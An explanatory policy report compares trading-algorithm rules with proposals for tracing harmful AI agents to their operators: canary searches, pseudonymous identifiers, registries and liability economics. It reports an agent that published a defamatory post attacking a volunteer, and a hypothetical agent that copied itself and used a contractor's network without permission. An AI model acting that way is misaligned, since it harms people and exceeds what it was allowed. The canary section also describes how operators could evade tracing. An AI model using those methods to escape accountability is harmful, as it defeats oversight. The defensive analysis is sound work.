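In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, tried to go further than brokers' checks by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Firms that traded futures by algorithm with their own money and connected directly to an exchange would have had to register with the CFTC, test and monitor their algorithms, and apply their own risk controls in addition to those of their brokers and the exchange.

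The most controversial part concerned source code, the written instructions that make up a program. Firms would have had to keep it in a repository and let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect it on request, like their other business records. Investigators would not have needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

Trading firms and exchanges objected that source code was their most valuable trade secret, and that hackers might steal it from a government agency. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that seizing the code without a subpoena threatened the owners' constitutional rights. Critics also thought the proposal covered too many firms. Supporters, including Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, replied that regulators couldn't reconstruct a market disruption without seeing the programs involved.

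In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would have limited registration to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Staff would have needed a subpoena or a special order approved by the commissioners to see source code. Giancarlo still opposed it, and he became chairman after the change of administration in 2017. In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, and that December it adopted three "risk principles" instead. The principles require exchanges to have rules against disruption by electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order, and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. They don't require traders to register, and they have no provision on source code.

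Source code would probably have helped investigators in a case like Knight's, where an old function was the cause. It would reveal much less about an AI agent. OpenClaw's code is public, but reading all of it would not explain why MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, its permissions and a log of what it did. These records may also contain the operator's private messages, so the argument over subpoenas would probably return.

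### India's rules for amateurs

India comes closest to having a regime for home-made agents. Its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), saw growing demand for automated trading from ordinary investors, who were connecting their own programs or ones they had bought to brokers' APIs. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) made the broker responsible for this traffic. A company that supplies trading programs acts as the broker's agent. SEBI avoided the question of whether software can be a legal agent, because the agent and the principal are both firms or people.

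How much an investor has to disclose depends on who wrote the program and how fast it trades. The threshold is 10 orders per second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, which summarises the standards of the National Stock Exchange (NSE):

| | Self-built, up to 10 orders a second | Self-built, faster | Bought from an approved provider |
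|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with the exchange | No | Yes, through the broker | Yes, at any speed |
| Identifier on each order | Generic code | Code unique to the program | Code unique to the program |
| Where the program runs | The investor's own computer or server | The investor's own computer or server | The broker's server |
| Changes to the program's logic | No approval needed | New approval needed | New approval needed |

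Every order that arrives through a customer's API counts as algorithmic, even if the program sending it is slow, and the broker must tag it accordingly. NSE rejects an order if one part of its tag marks it as automated and another part does not. An investor may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

The generic code doesn't identify anyone, so to trace a slow program, the exchange has to go through the broker. The broker may accept orders only if they use a key issued to the customer and come from a fixed internet address the broker has approved. According to *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular* (2025), a guide by Zerodha, one of India's largest brokers, each customer can use only one key for unregistered programs. Otherwise someone could stay under the limit by splitting a fast program among several keys. Zerodha explained in another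 post that the fixed address is also meant to stop unlicensed money managers from trading for many people with shared passwords.

NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) states that investors who build their own programs are responsible for the profit or loss, because the logic is theirs, and that brokers are responsible for the risk checks. Brokers must also detect and reject orders above the threshold from unregistered programs, and handle customers' complaints about automated trading. The exchange can use a kill switch against one program's identifier without cutting off the broker's other customers.

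FYERS's *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*, another broker's guide, says customers must complete a two-step login every trading day. A program therefore can't keep trading for weeks after its owner forgets about it, unless the owner has automated the login too. A daily login would have required MJ Rathbun's operator to return at least once a day and decide to let the agent continue, though it would not have prevented the agent's attack, which came less than a day into its run.

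SEBI's threshold is less suited to AI agents. It is based on speed because a fast program can disrupt a market, so an agent that thinks for a minute and places five orders a day will never need to register. Even above the threshold, the rule on changes is written for programs with fixed logic that someone edits from time to time, but an agent may reason differently about each trade without anyone editing it. One customer asked beneath Zerodha's guide how to connect an AI agent and what rules applied, and the published replies do not answer either question.

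The rules are stricter for anyone who sells such an agent to others. SEBI distinguishes "white box" programs, whose logic users can see and replicate, from "black box" programs, whose logic they can't. An agent driven by a large AI model would seem to be a black box, so its provider would have to register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the strategy, and register the program again whenever its logic changed.

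### India's first year

SEBI first planned to apply the rules from 1 August 2025, but brokers and software suppliers asked for more time. SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready start on 1 October and gave the others a series of deadlines. From 5 January 2026, a broker that missed them could not sign up new retail customers for API trading. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

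Brokers seem interested, although reliable figures are scarce. *More stockbrokers moving to algo trade, says Association of NSE Members* (Choudhary, 2026) reports a survey by a brokers' association in which more than half of the brokers had introduced or were piloting algorithmic trading, one in five had no plans to, and half named compliance as the industry's biggest concern. That was in February, before the rules were binding on everyone. Bajaj Broking (2026) launched a platform in October with ready-made registered strategies and a tool for building others. None of this shows how many investors run their own programs or how many programs the exchanges have registered.

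Figures for trading as a whole can't isolate the effect of the rules. The number of individuals trading derivatives fell by 18 percent to 8.75 million in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *Active derivatives traders fall 18% in FY26 to 8.75 million* (2026). But that year ended just before the rules became binding on all brokers. SEBI had also separately made derivatives harder to trade by raising minimum contract sizes and restricting weekly contracts, and a tax on trades had gone up.

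Zerodha cut the monthly price of its market data API from 2,000 to 500 rupees, explaining that the clearer rules had greatly reduced its regulatory risk. Some customers complained that home internet providers in their area would not sell them a fixed IP address. Another objected to showing a hard-won strategy to the exchange, much as American firms had objected to Regulation AT. Zerodha replied that institutions already did this and that NSE had to keep the details confidential.

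By November 2026 NSE was worried that brokers were putting ordinary customers in the category for people who write their own programs. Self-built programs can run on the customer's own machine, and slow ones need no registration, so the category offers a way around the stricter rules for bought programs. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that brokers must now have each customer in the category sign an undertaking, which confirms that the customer qualifies and gives up their right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the program's logic.

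A broker that fails to obtain the undertaking faces a penalty of 5,000 rupees per customer, up to 100,000 rupees, so violations beyond the first 20 customers add nothing to the penalty. That may not do much to deter a large broker that earns fees from thousands of misclassified customers. The undertaking also does more to shield the exchange from complaints than to protect anyone from a bad program.

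### Do the rules prevent errors or drive traders away?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often errors or manipulation occurred before and after any of these rules. Researchers have more often studied liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply people can trade. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (2021), by Bidisha Chakrabarty and colleagues, uses the SEC's ban on naked access as a natural experiment, comparing trading before and after the ban took effect. Because the study measures trading conditions, it does not establish whether the ban prevented another failure like Knight Capital's.

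Individual cases provide better evidence on errors. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares and briefly pushed down European markets before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

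The controls therefore prevented most of the mistake, but a limit on the total size of an order would have prevented all of it. The trader had also seen a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. Operators who approve an agent's actions one pop-up at a time could easily make the same mistake. Blocking certain actions outright is safer than relying on warnings, because people learn to click them away.

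*When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?* (2023), by Nidhi Aggarwal, Venkatesh Panchapagesan and Susan Thomas, suggests that exemptions can greatly weaken a fee's effect. The paper examined Indian fees on traders who place many orders for each trade they complete. When NSE applied a fee to all orders, traders placed fewer orders per trade and market quality improved. A later fee, which SEBI requested to slow high-frequency trading, exempted many orders and had little effect on either measure. Neither fee was an accountability rule, but the exemption for slow self-built programs could weaken SEBI's framework in a similar way.

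Traders move when a rule costs them enough and they can trade the same thing elsewhere. After Sweden doubled its tax on share trades in 1986, 60 percent of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes went to London, according to Steven Umlauf's *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (1993). Most trading was not yet automated then, and a tax on every trade is much more expensive than an identifier. France's 2012 tax on high-frequency trading provides little evidence of anyone moving, because it applied only to firms operating from France and most of the firms it might have affected were already based elsewhere.

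There is no comparable evidence that identification rules alone have driven algorithmic traders abroad. One reason may be that the rules apply to anyone who trades on the market, wherever they are. A trader in Singapore who wants to buy shares on NSE still has to go through a broker that NSE accepts. When a Zerodha customer asked whether he could avoid the fixed address by trading on Mumbai's other main exchange, Zerodha said he couldn't, because SEBI's rule covers both. Traders might instead turn to other assets, such as cryptocurrencies on lightly regulated exchanges, but a study of share trading alone would miss that.

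### What online platforms lack

The most important difference is that traders can reach a stock exchange only through a member firm, which can lose its licence. GitHub accepts code from anyone with an email address, and an agent it turns away can go elsewhere. A broker also has a financial reason to check orders, since it may have to pay if its customer can't. GitHub's terms instead pass costs from the platform to the operator.

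Brokers require customers to put up money in advance, so traders are less likely to be judgment-proof, or too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Hardly any platform requires a deposit from a bot's operator. A deposit proportional to the risk would be difficult to set, because nobody can calculate the harm an agent might do by publishing blog posts the way a broker can calculate what a position might lose by tomorrow.

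Platforms mainly record what an account did and from which address. They don't usually know the operator's legal name, which model was running or who last changed its instructions. Codes that stay with an agent across sites could provide some of this information. A platform can shut down an account as fast as an exchange can block a trading program, but the agent keeps running on its operator's computer.

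Harm on an exchange is also easier to recognise in advance. A computer can detect an order that is a hundred times too large, but it can't reliably distinguish fair criticism of a volunteer from defamation. Broker-style checks would therefore work best for agents whose actions can be counted or measured, such as those that make payments, buy tickets or send emails. A bank could cap what an agent spends in a day, and an email provider could cap how many strangers it contacts. Neither cap would have stopped MJ Rathbun, because it did its harm with a single blog post.

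## Can a bot be traced to the person who released it?

A broker checks a customer's identity before the first trade, so it can tell an exchange whose program sent an order. Someone harmed by a bot elsewhere online usually starts with only a username and the bot's posts. Investigators can work backwards from these through any records that companies have kept, or governments and platforms can require operators to register before they release a bot. Working backwards places no burden on careful operators, but it fails if nobody kept the right record. Registration creates that record in advance, but only for operators who register.

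### Following the records

Suppose Scott Shambaugh had wanted to sue the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun. GitHub had an email address for the account and probably a list of the internet addresses it had connected from. The email company might have had a phone number, and an internet provider could have matched one of those internet addresses to a subscriber. If the operator paid for any of the agent's models, a card company had the operator's name. Each company had part of the information, and most would have refused to hand it over without a court order.

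English courts can order anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to reveal who the wrongdoer is. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 decision in which the House of Lords made customs officials identify the importers of a patented chemical. In the US, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many American courts examine the claim before they let the victim learn the person's identity. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a claimant must try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements, and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's interest in staying anonymous. Dendrite, a software company that wanted Yahoo to identify a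 critic, lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

Shambaugh might have passed this test, since he could point to particular sentences and show that some details were invented. He would then have had to do the same with the email company and the internet provider. Even then, he might have found only a false name or a VPN, a service that hides its users' internet addresses.

Even a technology company can have trouble finding out who is responsible for the agents attacking it. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in five days before OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. The connection became clear only when Hugging Face's investigation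 converged with a separate one at OpenAI.

Chocron and colleagues think that existing methods work well enough for a single incident but are too slow for thousands. They compare the problem to processing reports of software flaws. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 such reports in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. Investigations that each need several companies and a court would fall behind much sooner.

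### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

The paper's alternative relies on the fact that most capable agents run on models hosted by a company, the vendor. The victim can see what the agent does but not which vendor or customer is behind it, while the vendor knows which customer sent each request to the model but not what the agent then did in the outside world. The paper proposes linking the agent's actions to the customer with a canary, a distinctive signal that investigators plant where the agent will read it.

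Suppose an agent keeps sending abusive emails to a charity. The protocol would work like this:

1. The charity complains to an authority that vendors have agreed to deal with, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team. The authority replies to the agent with an email containing an invented case number, and records the time.
2. To answer the email, the agent sends its text to the model. The vendor's log now contains the case number, next to the customer's account.
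3. The authority gives the case number and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. The vendors search only the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The vendor that finds a match knows which account is responsible. It can warn the customer, suspend the account, or disclose the customer's details if the law requires it.

The search identifies an account rather than a person. If the customer signed up with a stolen card or used someone else's access key, investigators still have to follow the records from that account to look for the person who released the bot.

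The agent also has to read the canary, which is easy to arrange if it answers messages. If it chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there. An agent that has already stopped is harder to trace, but it may still be possible, because under the paper's method any sufficiently long and unusual passage the agent has read can serve as a canary. Shambaugh's comment closing MJ Rathbun's proposal might have qualified. The agent must have read it, and GitHub recorded when he posted it. Other people's AI tools could have read the same public page, but probably few did in the first few minutes.

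### How well the canaries work

An exact string such as a case number works almost perfectly for tracing a bot whose operator isn't trying to hide. The researchers recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's responses. The main risk is that the agent's software discards the string before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a web page. Visible text survives this better than hidden page data.

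A malicious operator can defeat exact-string canaries by having a second program paraphrase everything before it reaches the vendor, so the researchers also tested canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. None of these features is unusual alone, so the authority secretly picks a few at random from a long list and works them into what the agent reads. The vendor runs a classifier over the active sessions and reports any with enough of the chosen features. In the tests summarised below, the researchers planted five features and required three matches for conversations and four for the other two settings.

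| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general paraphrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations were active during the window, the 1.5 percent error rate in the last column would put about 150 innocent ones on the list along with the right one. A stricter setting, requiring six of nine planted features, cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 innocent conversations, but finds only 79 percent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review. The authority could probably shorten the list by planting a second set of features and keeping only the accounts that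 matched both times.

A knowledgeable operator can also evade tracing most effectively in conversations, because a short message expresses each feature in only one or two places. Planting more features helps the vendor, which still found 84.7 percent of the conversations after targeted rewriting when it used nine features instead of five. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would seriously hamper an agent running a scam. An operator could instead have the agent ignore any conversation that contained enough of the listed features, but at the stricter setting the agent would also ignore 84 percent of ordinary conversations.

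These figures come from synthetic conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, not from a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The error rate for hacking was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions. The evidence is good for exact strings and careless operators, but more tentative for adversarial ones.

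The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computer, since no vendor has a log to search. The paper excludes such agents and argues that even criminals prefer hosted models because those models are more capable. It cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. The argument is good for espionage but much weaker for harassment, because writing a nasty blog post doesn't require the best model available.

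### Identifying the person or identifying the AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two identification problems. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a human. "Thick" identification tells one AI from another by sorting AIs into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

A hypothetical case set in 2030 illustrates the difficulty. A user lets an AI app improve a slow home internet connection. The app makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies and a network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits that its agent approved the connection. It isn't clear whether the 17 copies are one AI or many.

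Holding a registrant liable requires knowing only which registrant an agent was working for. If all 17 copies were working for the same registrant, that person is responsible for them however they are counted. But one registrant's agents must be distinguishable from another's, since the agent that approved the connection might have belonged to the mapping service. A useful identifier therefore has to be attached to each action. An identifier that appeared only when the user installed the app would not show who was responsible for the connection.

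Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identification won't be enough as agents become more independent, because they will make many decisions that no human reviews. They want the law to give AIs incentives of their own, which requires knowing which AI to penalise. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate, so anyone could trace the act to the company and then to its owners. The company would lose money if its AIs broke the law, and the AIs would supposedly try to avoid this because they need the money for their own goals.

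The second half of the argument is speculative, since it assumes that AIs will have lasting goals and respond to losses as a firm does. The certificate would be useful even if they don't. But the company form could weaken registrant liability. The owners would be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For any other harm, a victim could collect only what the A-corp owned. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that people might use legal personhood for agents to evade liability. They also report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create companies of this kind, and that a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July 2026.

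### Identifiers that hide the operator's name

Hadfield and colleagues prefer to start with identifiers. They describe a design from an August 2026 workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators discussed how to make agents accountable. The design centers on the pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. An agent would get a PPID by registering with a third-party registry, which would link it to a legally responsible person or company, in most cases the operator.

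"Pseudonymous" means the code doesn't reveal the name behind it. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each site or business receives a different code for the same user. A shop and a forum that dealt with the same agent then couldn't use the codes to combine what they know about its owner.

Anyone who deals with the agent can choose how much to check. A forum might ignore identity, or only confirm that a valid code exists. A bank asked to move a large sum might query the agent's profile, which the registry also keeps. The profile would normally list the model behind the agent, the company that provides it, the person it acts for, and what that person has authorised it to do. An agent has to show more when the stakes are higher, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

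The proposal is less definite about who can unmask the operator. At one point it compares the code to a licence plate and says that affected parties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". Later it suggests that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only if the agent had caused harm, and only through due process of law. The escrow version protects operators much better. If a registry answered any plausible request, a registered operator would be easier to expose than an anonymous poster is today under a test like the one in *Dendrite*.

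Pairwise codes also make it harder for victims to find each other. Ten people harassed by the same agent on ten sites would see ten different codes, and might never discover that they had the same complaint. Only the registry could link the codes, so it would need a duty to collect complaints as well as answer questions.

Agents are easy to copy, so the proposal requires identifiers to record which agent descends from which and what each may do. Without such a record, an operator could register one well-behaved agent and release a hundred copies under its identifier. This might not matter much for liability, because all the copies would lead to the same person. It matters more to a bank that wants to know whether the particular copy it is dealing with may spend money.

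The workshop's design needs no new law or government body. It could begin with companies adopting technical standards, many of which already exist. That makes it easy to start, but a careless hobbyist can ignore it until a site they want to use requires a code.

### Bonds, domain names and security chips

Other proposals differ mainly in what they ask of the registrant and what they offer in return. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, borrows from company law and would have three levels of registration:

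- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can at least see that it exists.
- Standard registration records defined facts about the agent and gives the registrant legal protections. The proposal draws on limited liability, which normally stops creditors from reaching an owner's personal assets. Courts could set it aside if the owner abused it, as they can with companies.
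- Full registration requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available to pay claims. The registrant must also accept a contract, readable by both people and software, that sets out how to resolve disputes.

The bond is the most valuable part for victims because it addresses the problem of operators who can't pay damages. None of the other schemes here guarantees that a person, once found, can pay. Werbach also expects registration to produce the data insurers need to price the risk, which would let the scheme sustain itself without government mandates.

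Limited liability gives anonymous hobbyists little incentive to register. A company that expects lawsuits would value a cap on its losses, but a hobbyist whom nobody can identify has little to fear from lawsuits. Registering would end that anonymity and create the risk that the cap is meant to limit. For those who do register, the cap shifts some of the loss to victims, so its fairness depends on the size of the bond.

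The proposed .agent domain would use the existing system for managing website names. ICANN, which oversees that system, opened applications in 2026 for new domain endings to join existing ones such as .com, for the first time since 2012. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, advises one bidder, the Agent Community Foundation. The foundation wants to run .agent as a community registry with strict rules on transparency and liability, roughly as .edu is reserved for educational institutions. Dyson would also require every registrant to carry liability insurance, because she would trust an insurer with money at risk more than a marketing firm.

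Applications were due on 12 August 2026, and the foundation hoped for a decision in 2027. Dyson expected commercial rivals, including the AI tools company Vercel, to compete if the name went to auction. A commercial winner might set much looser rules. Whoever wins, an agent doesn't need a web address ending in .agent to send emails or post on GitHub, so the name would not have helped Shambaugh. It would work as a mark of quality for operators who want customers to trust them, and might help a customer choose between two booking agents.

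In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes tying identities to physical hardware. This is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the organisation has not endorsed this one. The latest version dates from October 2026.

Its main purpose is to stop one person from cheaply creating thousands of identities. At the top two of its five levels, each identity needs its own security chip or physical token, which the manufacturer vouches is genuine, so a thousand identities would require about a thousand devices. The next two levels cover keys protected by other hardware or by a cloud company. The lowest level accepts a key held in ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to create, and labels it as such.

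The scheme gives an agent a lasting identity but does not ensure that the agent can be traced to its operator, which registrant liability requires. Its central records must not contain the operator's contact details, though registrars, the firms that enrol agents, may keep them separately. The draft allows for a human operator but does not require one. An agent also keeps its identity when it changes hands. A victim could therefore learn that the agent attacking them today attacked someone else last year, without learning who ran it on either occasion. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, the draft provides one element of thick identification and leaves thin identification to others.

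It also rules out an administrative "kill switch", so no authority could erase or revoke an agent's identity, though websites could refuse to deal with the agent. This protects operators from a registry that abuses its power, but it removes the sanction licensing systems normally rely on.

### What Senator Warner's bill would register

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed the only scheme discussed here that is backed by a government registry. He first released a discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). U.S. Senate records show that he introduced the bill, S. 5051, three weeks later, on 21 July 2026, and that it went to the commerce committee.

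The draft bill is mainly about competition. It would require large platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers, to let users send an agent of their choice, on the same terms as the users themselves. Amazon could no longer simply shut out a rival's shopping agent, as it has tried to do with Perplexity's. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* explains that the bill would also prohibit platforms from supplying "double agents", assistants that secretly serve the platform at the user's expense.

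In return, agents would have to come from a registered source. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a registry at the FTC "for trusted AI agents", in which the agents' providers would register. If someone subscribed to a company's shopping agent, the registry would list the company, not the subscriber. A provider could register by declaring that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the declaration, and the FTC could later remove a provider that broke the rules.

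The June draft, however, defines a provider to include "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". A hobbyist who runs a personal agent would therefore have to register with the FTC before connecting it to a large platform's official interface. This may be a drafting accident, since a federal filing is a lot to ask of someone who wants software to sort their Facebook messages. But this definition comes closer to registrant liability than any other part of the bill.

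Most of the duties in the draft protect the agent's user, not strangers. The agent must follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and refrain from selling the user's data. It must keep real-time records of what it does and give them to the user on request, but the user can order it to delete them. A user whose agent harassed someone could therefore lawfully have the evidence erased, unless another law required them to keep it. The agent must also act with the care of a prudent person, a broader duty that might cover strangers. But the draft names users, platforms and even agents among those who may complain to the FTC, and doesn't mention other people an agent harms.

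The bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how the user, the merchant, the platform and the provider should divide the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes by agents.

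An agent can also avoid the official interface. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address agents that control a person's browser and act as if they were that person. Platforms find these agents the hardest to detect, so using one is an obvious way for an operator to stay out of the registry.

### Three operators

Three typical operators show where each method works. The first pays for an agent that a company hosts and runs. The second runs agent software independently and switches among model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The third uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a home computer.

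| Method | Subscriber to a hosted agent | Hobbyist who switches providers | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | The agent company has the customer's details | Each provider has part of the trail | Platforms and internet providers may have some |
| Canary search | Works well | Works if enough signals reach one vendor | Fails |
| Pseudonymous identifier | The company could register its customers | Works if a site demands it | Works if a site demands it |
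| Werbach's registration | The company has reason to join | Little reason to join | Little reason to join |
| .agent domain | The company might register | Only if the hobbyist wants the name | Only if the operator wants the name |
| Drake's registry | Recognises the agent, not the person | Recognises the agent, not the person | Recognises the agent, not the person |
| S. 5051 | The company registers, the subscriber does not | Under the June draft, registers to use official interfaces | Under the June draft, registers to use official interfaces |

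The subscriber is easy to trace under almost any scheme, because the company that hosts the agent has a customer record and usually a payment card on file. Registering each subscriber separately would therefore add little. S. 5051 doesn't register subscribers, but it would still help, because a victim who could identify the company would know where to send a subpoena.

A hobbyist who switches providers is harder to find but can still be found. An exact string needs to reach only one vendor, so the authority can send the same request to all of them. Canaries based on style are more likely to fail, because an agent that read five planted features might send two to one vendor and three to another, and neither might see enough to report a match. Switching would also make it more important for every major vendor to cooperate, because the operator could favour those that don't. Some hobbyists reach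 models through a reseller, so the vendor may see only the reseller's account, and the reseller would have to search its own records.

When someone runs an open-weight model, investigators again have to rely on the traces the agent leaves on other people's systems. Under Drake's levels, a home computer with a suitable security chip can qualify for the highest level of assurance, while a well-documented company agent in a data centre may get a lower one because it runs on virtual hardware. The level describes how hard the identity is to copy, so a website would be mistaken to treat it as a sign of accountability.

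Only a rule at the point of entry covers all three. If GitHub refused code from any declared agent without an identifier, the rule would apply wherever the model ran. But an agent could still pose as a human, and a site that wanted to prevent this would have to check its human users too.

### The privacy objection

A registry that can identify the operator of a harassing agent can also identify the person behind a bot that publishes leaked documents or mocks a president. Centralised records can reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong, since an agent's history shows what its owner buys, reads and asks about. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that people may have to keep proving they are not agents. They recommend collecting as little data as possible and setting clear rules about who may use it.

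Pseudonymous registration partly addresses the objection, because it hides the operator's name from the public and makes it harder for websites to combine their records. The Consolidated Audit Trail for American share trading now protects most individual customers in a similar way.

A pseudonym offers much less protection against the registry, a hacker who breaks into it, or a government that can order it to disclose names. Splitting the records would help against the first two. For instance, one organisation could keep the codes and another the names, so that neither could identify anyone alone. Protection against a government depends on the legal test for disclosure. If officials can obtain a name by asserting that an agent caused harm, a pseudonym does little to protect their critics. A good test would resemble the one in *Dendrite*. The operator would be notified and could object through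 a lawyer without revealing their name, and officials would have to present evidence of a specific wrong before any disclosure. Countries will set different tests, and a registry that operates in many of them may face demands from the least scrupulous governments.

Chocron and colleagues present their protocol as less intrusive because ordinary operators neither register nor identify themselves. Authorities would have to authenticate their requests, vendors would limit and record them, and the search would run inside the vendor's systems. This avoids a central list of names, but it requires vendors to keep a searchable copy, at least for a while, of what their customers' agents read. For an agent that handles email, that includes messages from people who never agreed to deal with an AI company. The paper also counts platforms' abuse teams among the authorities that could ask for a search,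 so requests would not always come from a court. When a search based on style returned 150 innocent conversations and one guilty one, the vendor's staff might have to read strangers' messages to find the guilty one.

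## Does liability lead operators to configure bots more safely?

Being able to trace a bot to its operator makes later bots safer only if operators expect to pay for harm and change their settings as a result. The standard economic theory of liability predicts which operators will do this by assuming that people take a precaution when it costs less than the payments it is likely to save them. No one seems to have tested its predictions on people who run agents, but there is evidence from drivers, fuel tank owners and oil producers.

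### The operator's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated offenders as ordinary people who commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in another way. On this view, a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment should reduce offending.

Liability also gives people less incentive to prevent accidents when they are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Shavell (1986) showed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident for which they would owe $100,000 exactly like one for which they would owe $30,000, since they lose everything either way.

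Putting the two ideas together, an operator chooses the level of care that minimises

x + q × p(x) × min(D, y)

Here x is the yearly cost of care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, and q is the chance that a victim identifies the operator and makes them pay. The last term is the smaller of D, the damages due, and y, the operator's assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses the same formula without q, because its model assumes that everyone who causes harm is held liable.

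Suppose an agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing $50,000 in harm. The operator could cut that chance to 1 percent by spending $600 a year on care, such as checking the agent's posts before they go out. This care would prevent $1,500 in expected harm a year (3 percent of $50,000), so it would benefit society more than it costs.

The operator saves 1,500 only if they are certain to have to pay. If the chance of having to pay is q, they save 1,500 × q, which exceeds the 600 cost of taking care only when q is above 40 percent. An operator with assets of 10,000 saves at most 300 (3 percent of 10,000), so they never take care, even if victims always find them.

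Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise other economists for treating defendants who disappear and defendants who can't pay as the same problem. The example supports them, because the two problems need different remedies. If victims catch a wealthy operator only one time in five, a court could restore the incentive to take care by awarding more than 100,000 instead of 50,000. A larger award would not change the behaviour of the operator who owns 10,000, because he could not pay it.

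That operator might still respond to penalties other than damages. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people with few assets, although prison is expensive for society. The threat of losing their reputation or a long-held account could also deter the operator. If they were certain to be caught, they would take care as long as they also stood to lose something they valued at more than another 10,000.

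One objection is that hobbyists don't make such calculations. MJ Rathbun's operator probably had no idea whether the chance of harm was 4 percent or 0.04 percent. People who underestimate the risk will take too little care even if they are rich and easy to find. Still, the operator's choices fit the theory in one respect. The operator protected their own data but not the strangers whose losses they did not expect to bear.

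### What negligence and strict liability each encourage

The example so far assumes strict liability. Care is worth more to the operator under negligence, because taking reasonable care removes liability. The table assumes that the law requires 600 of care and that courts never make mistakes.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly damages without care | 2,000 | 2,000 |
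| Expected yearly damages with care | 500 | 0 |
| Saving from care | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Chance of having to pay above which care is worthwhile | 40% | 30% |
| Assets above which care is worthwhile, if payment is certain | 20,000 | 15,000 |

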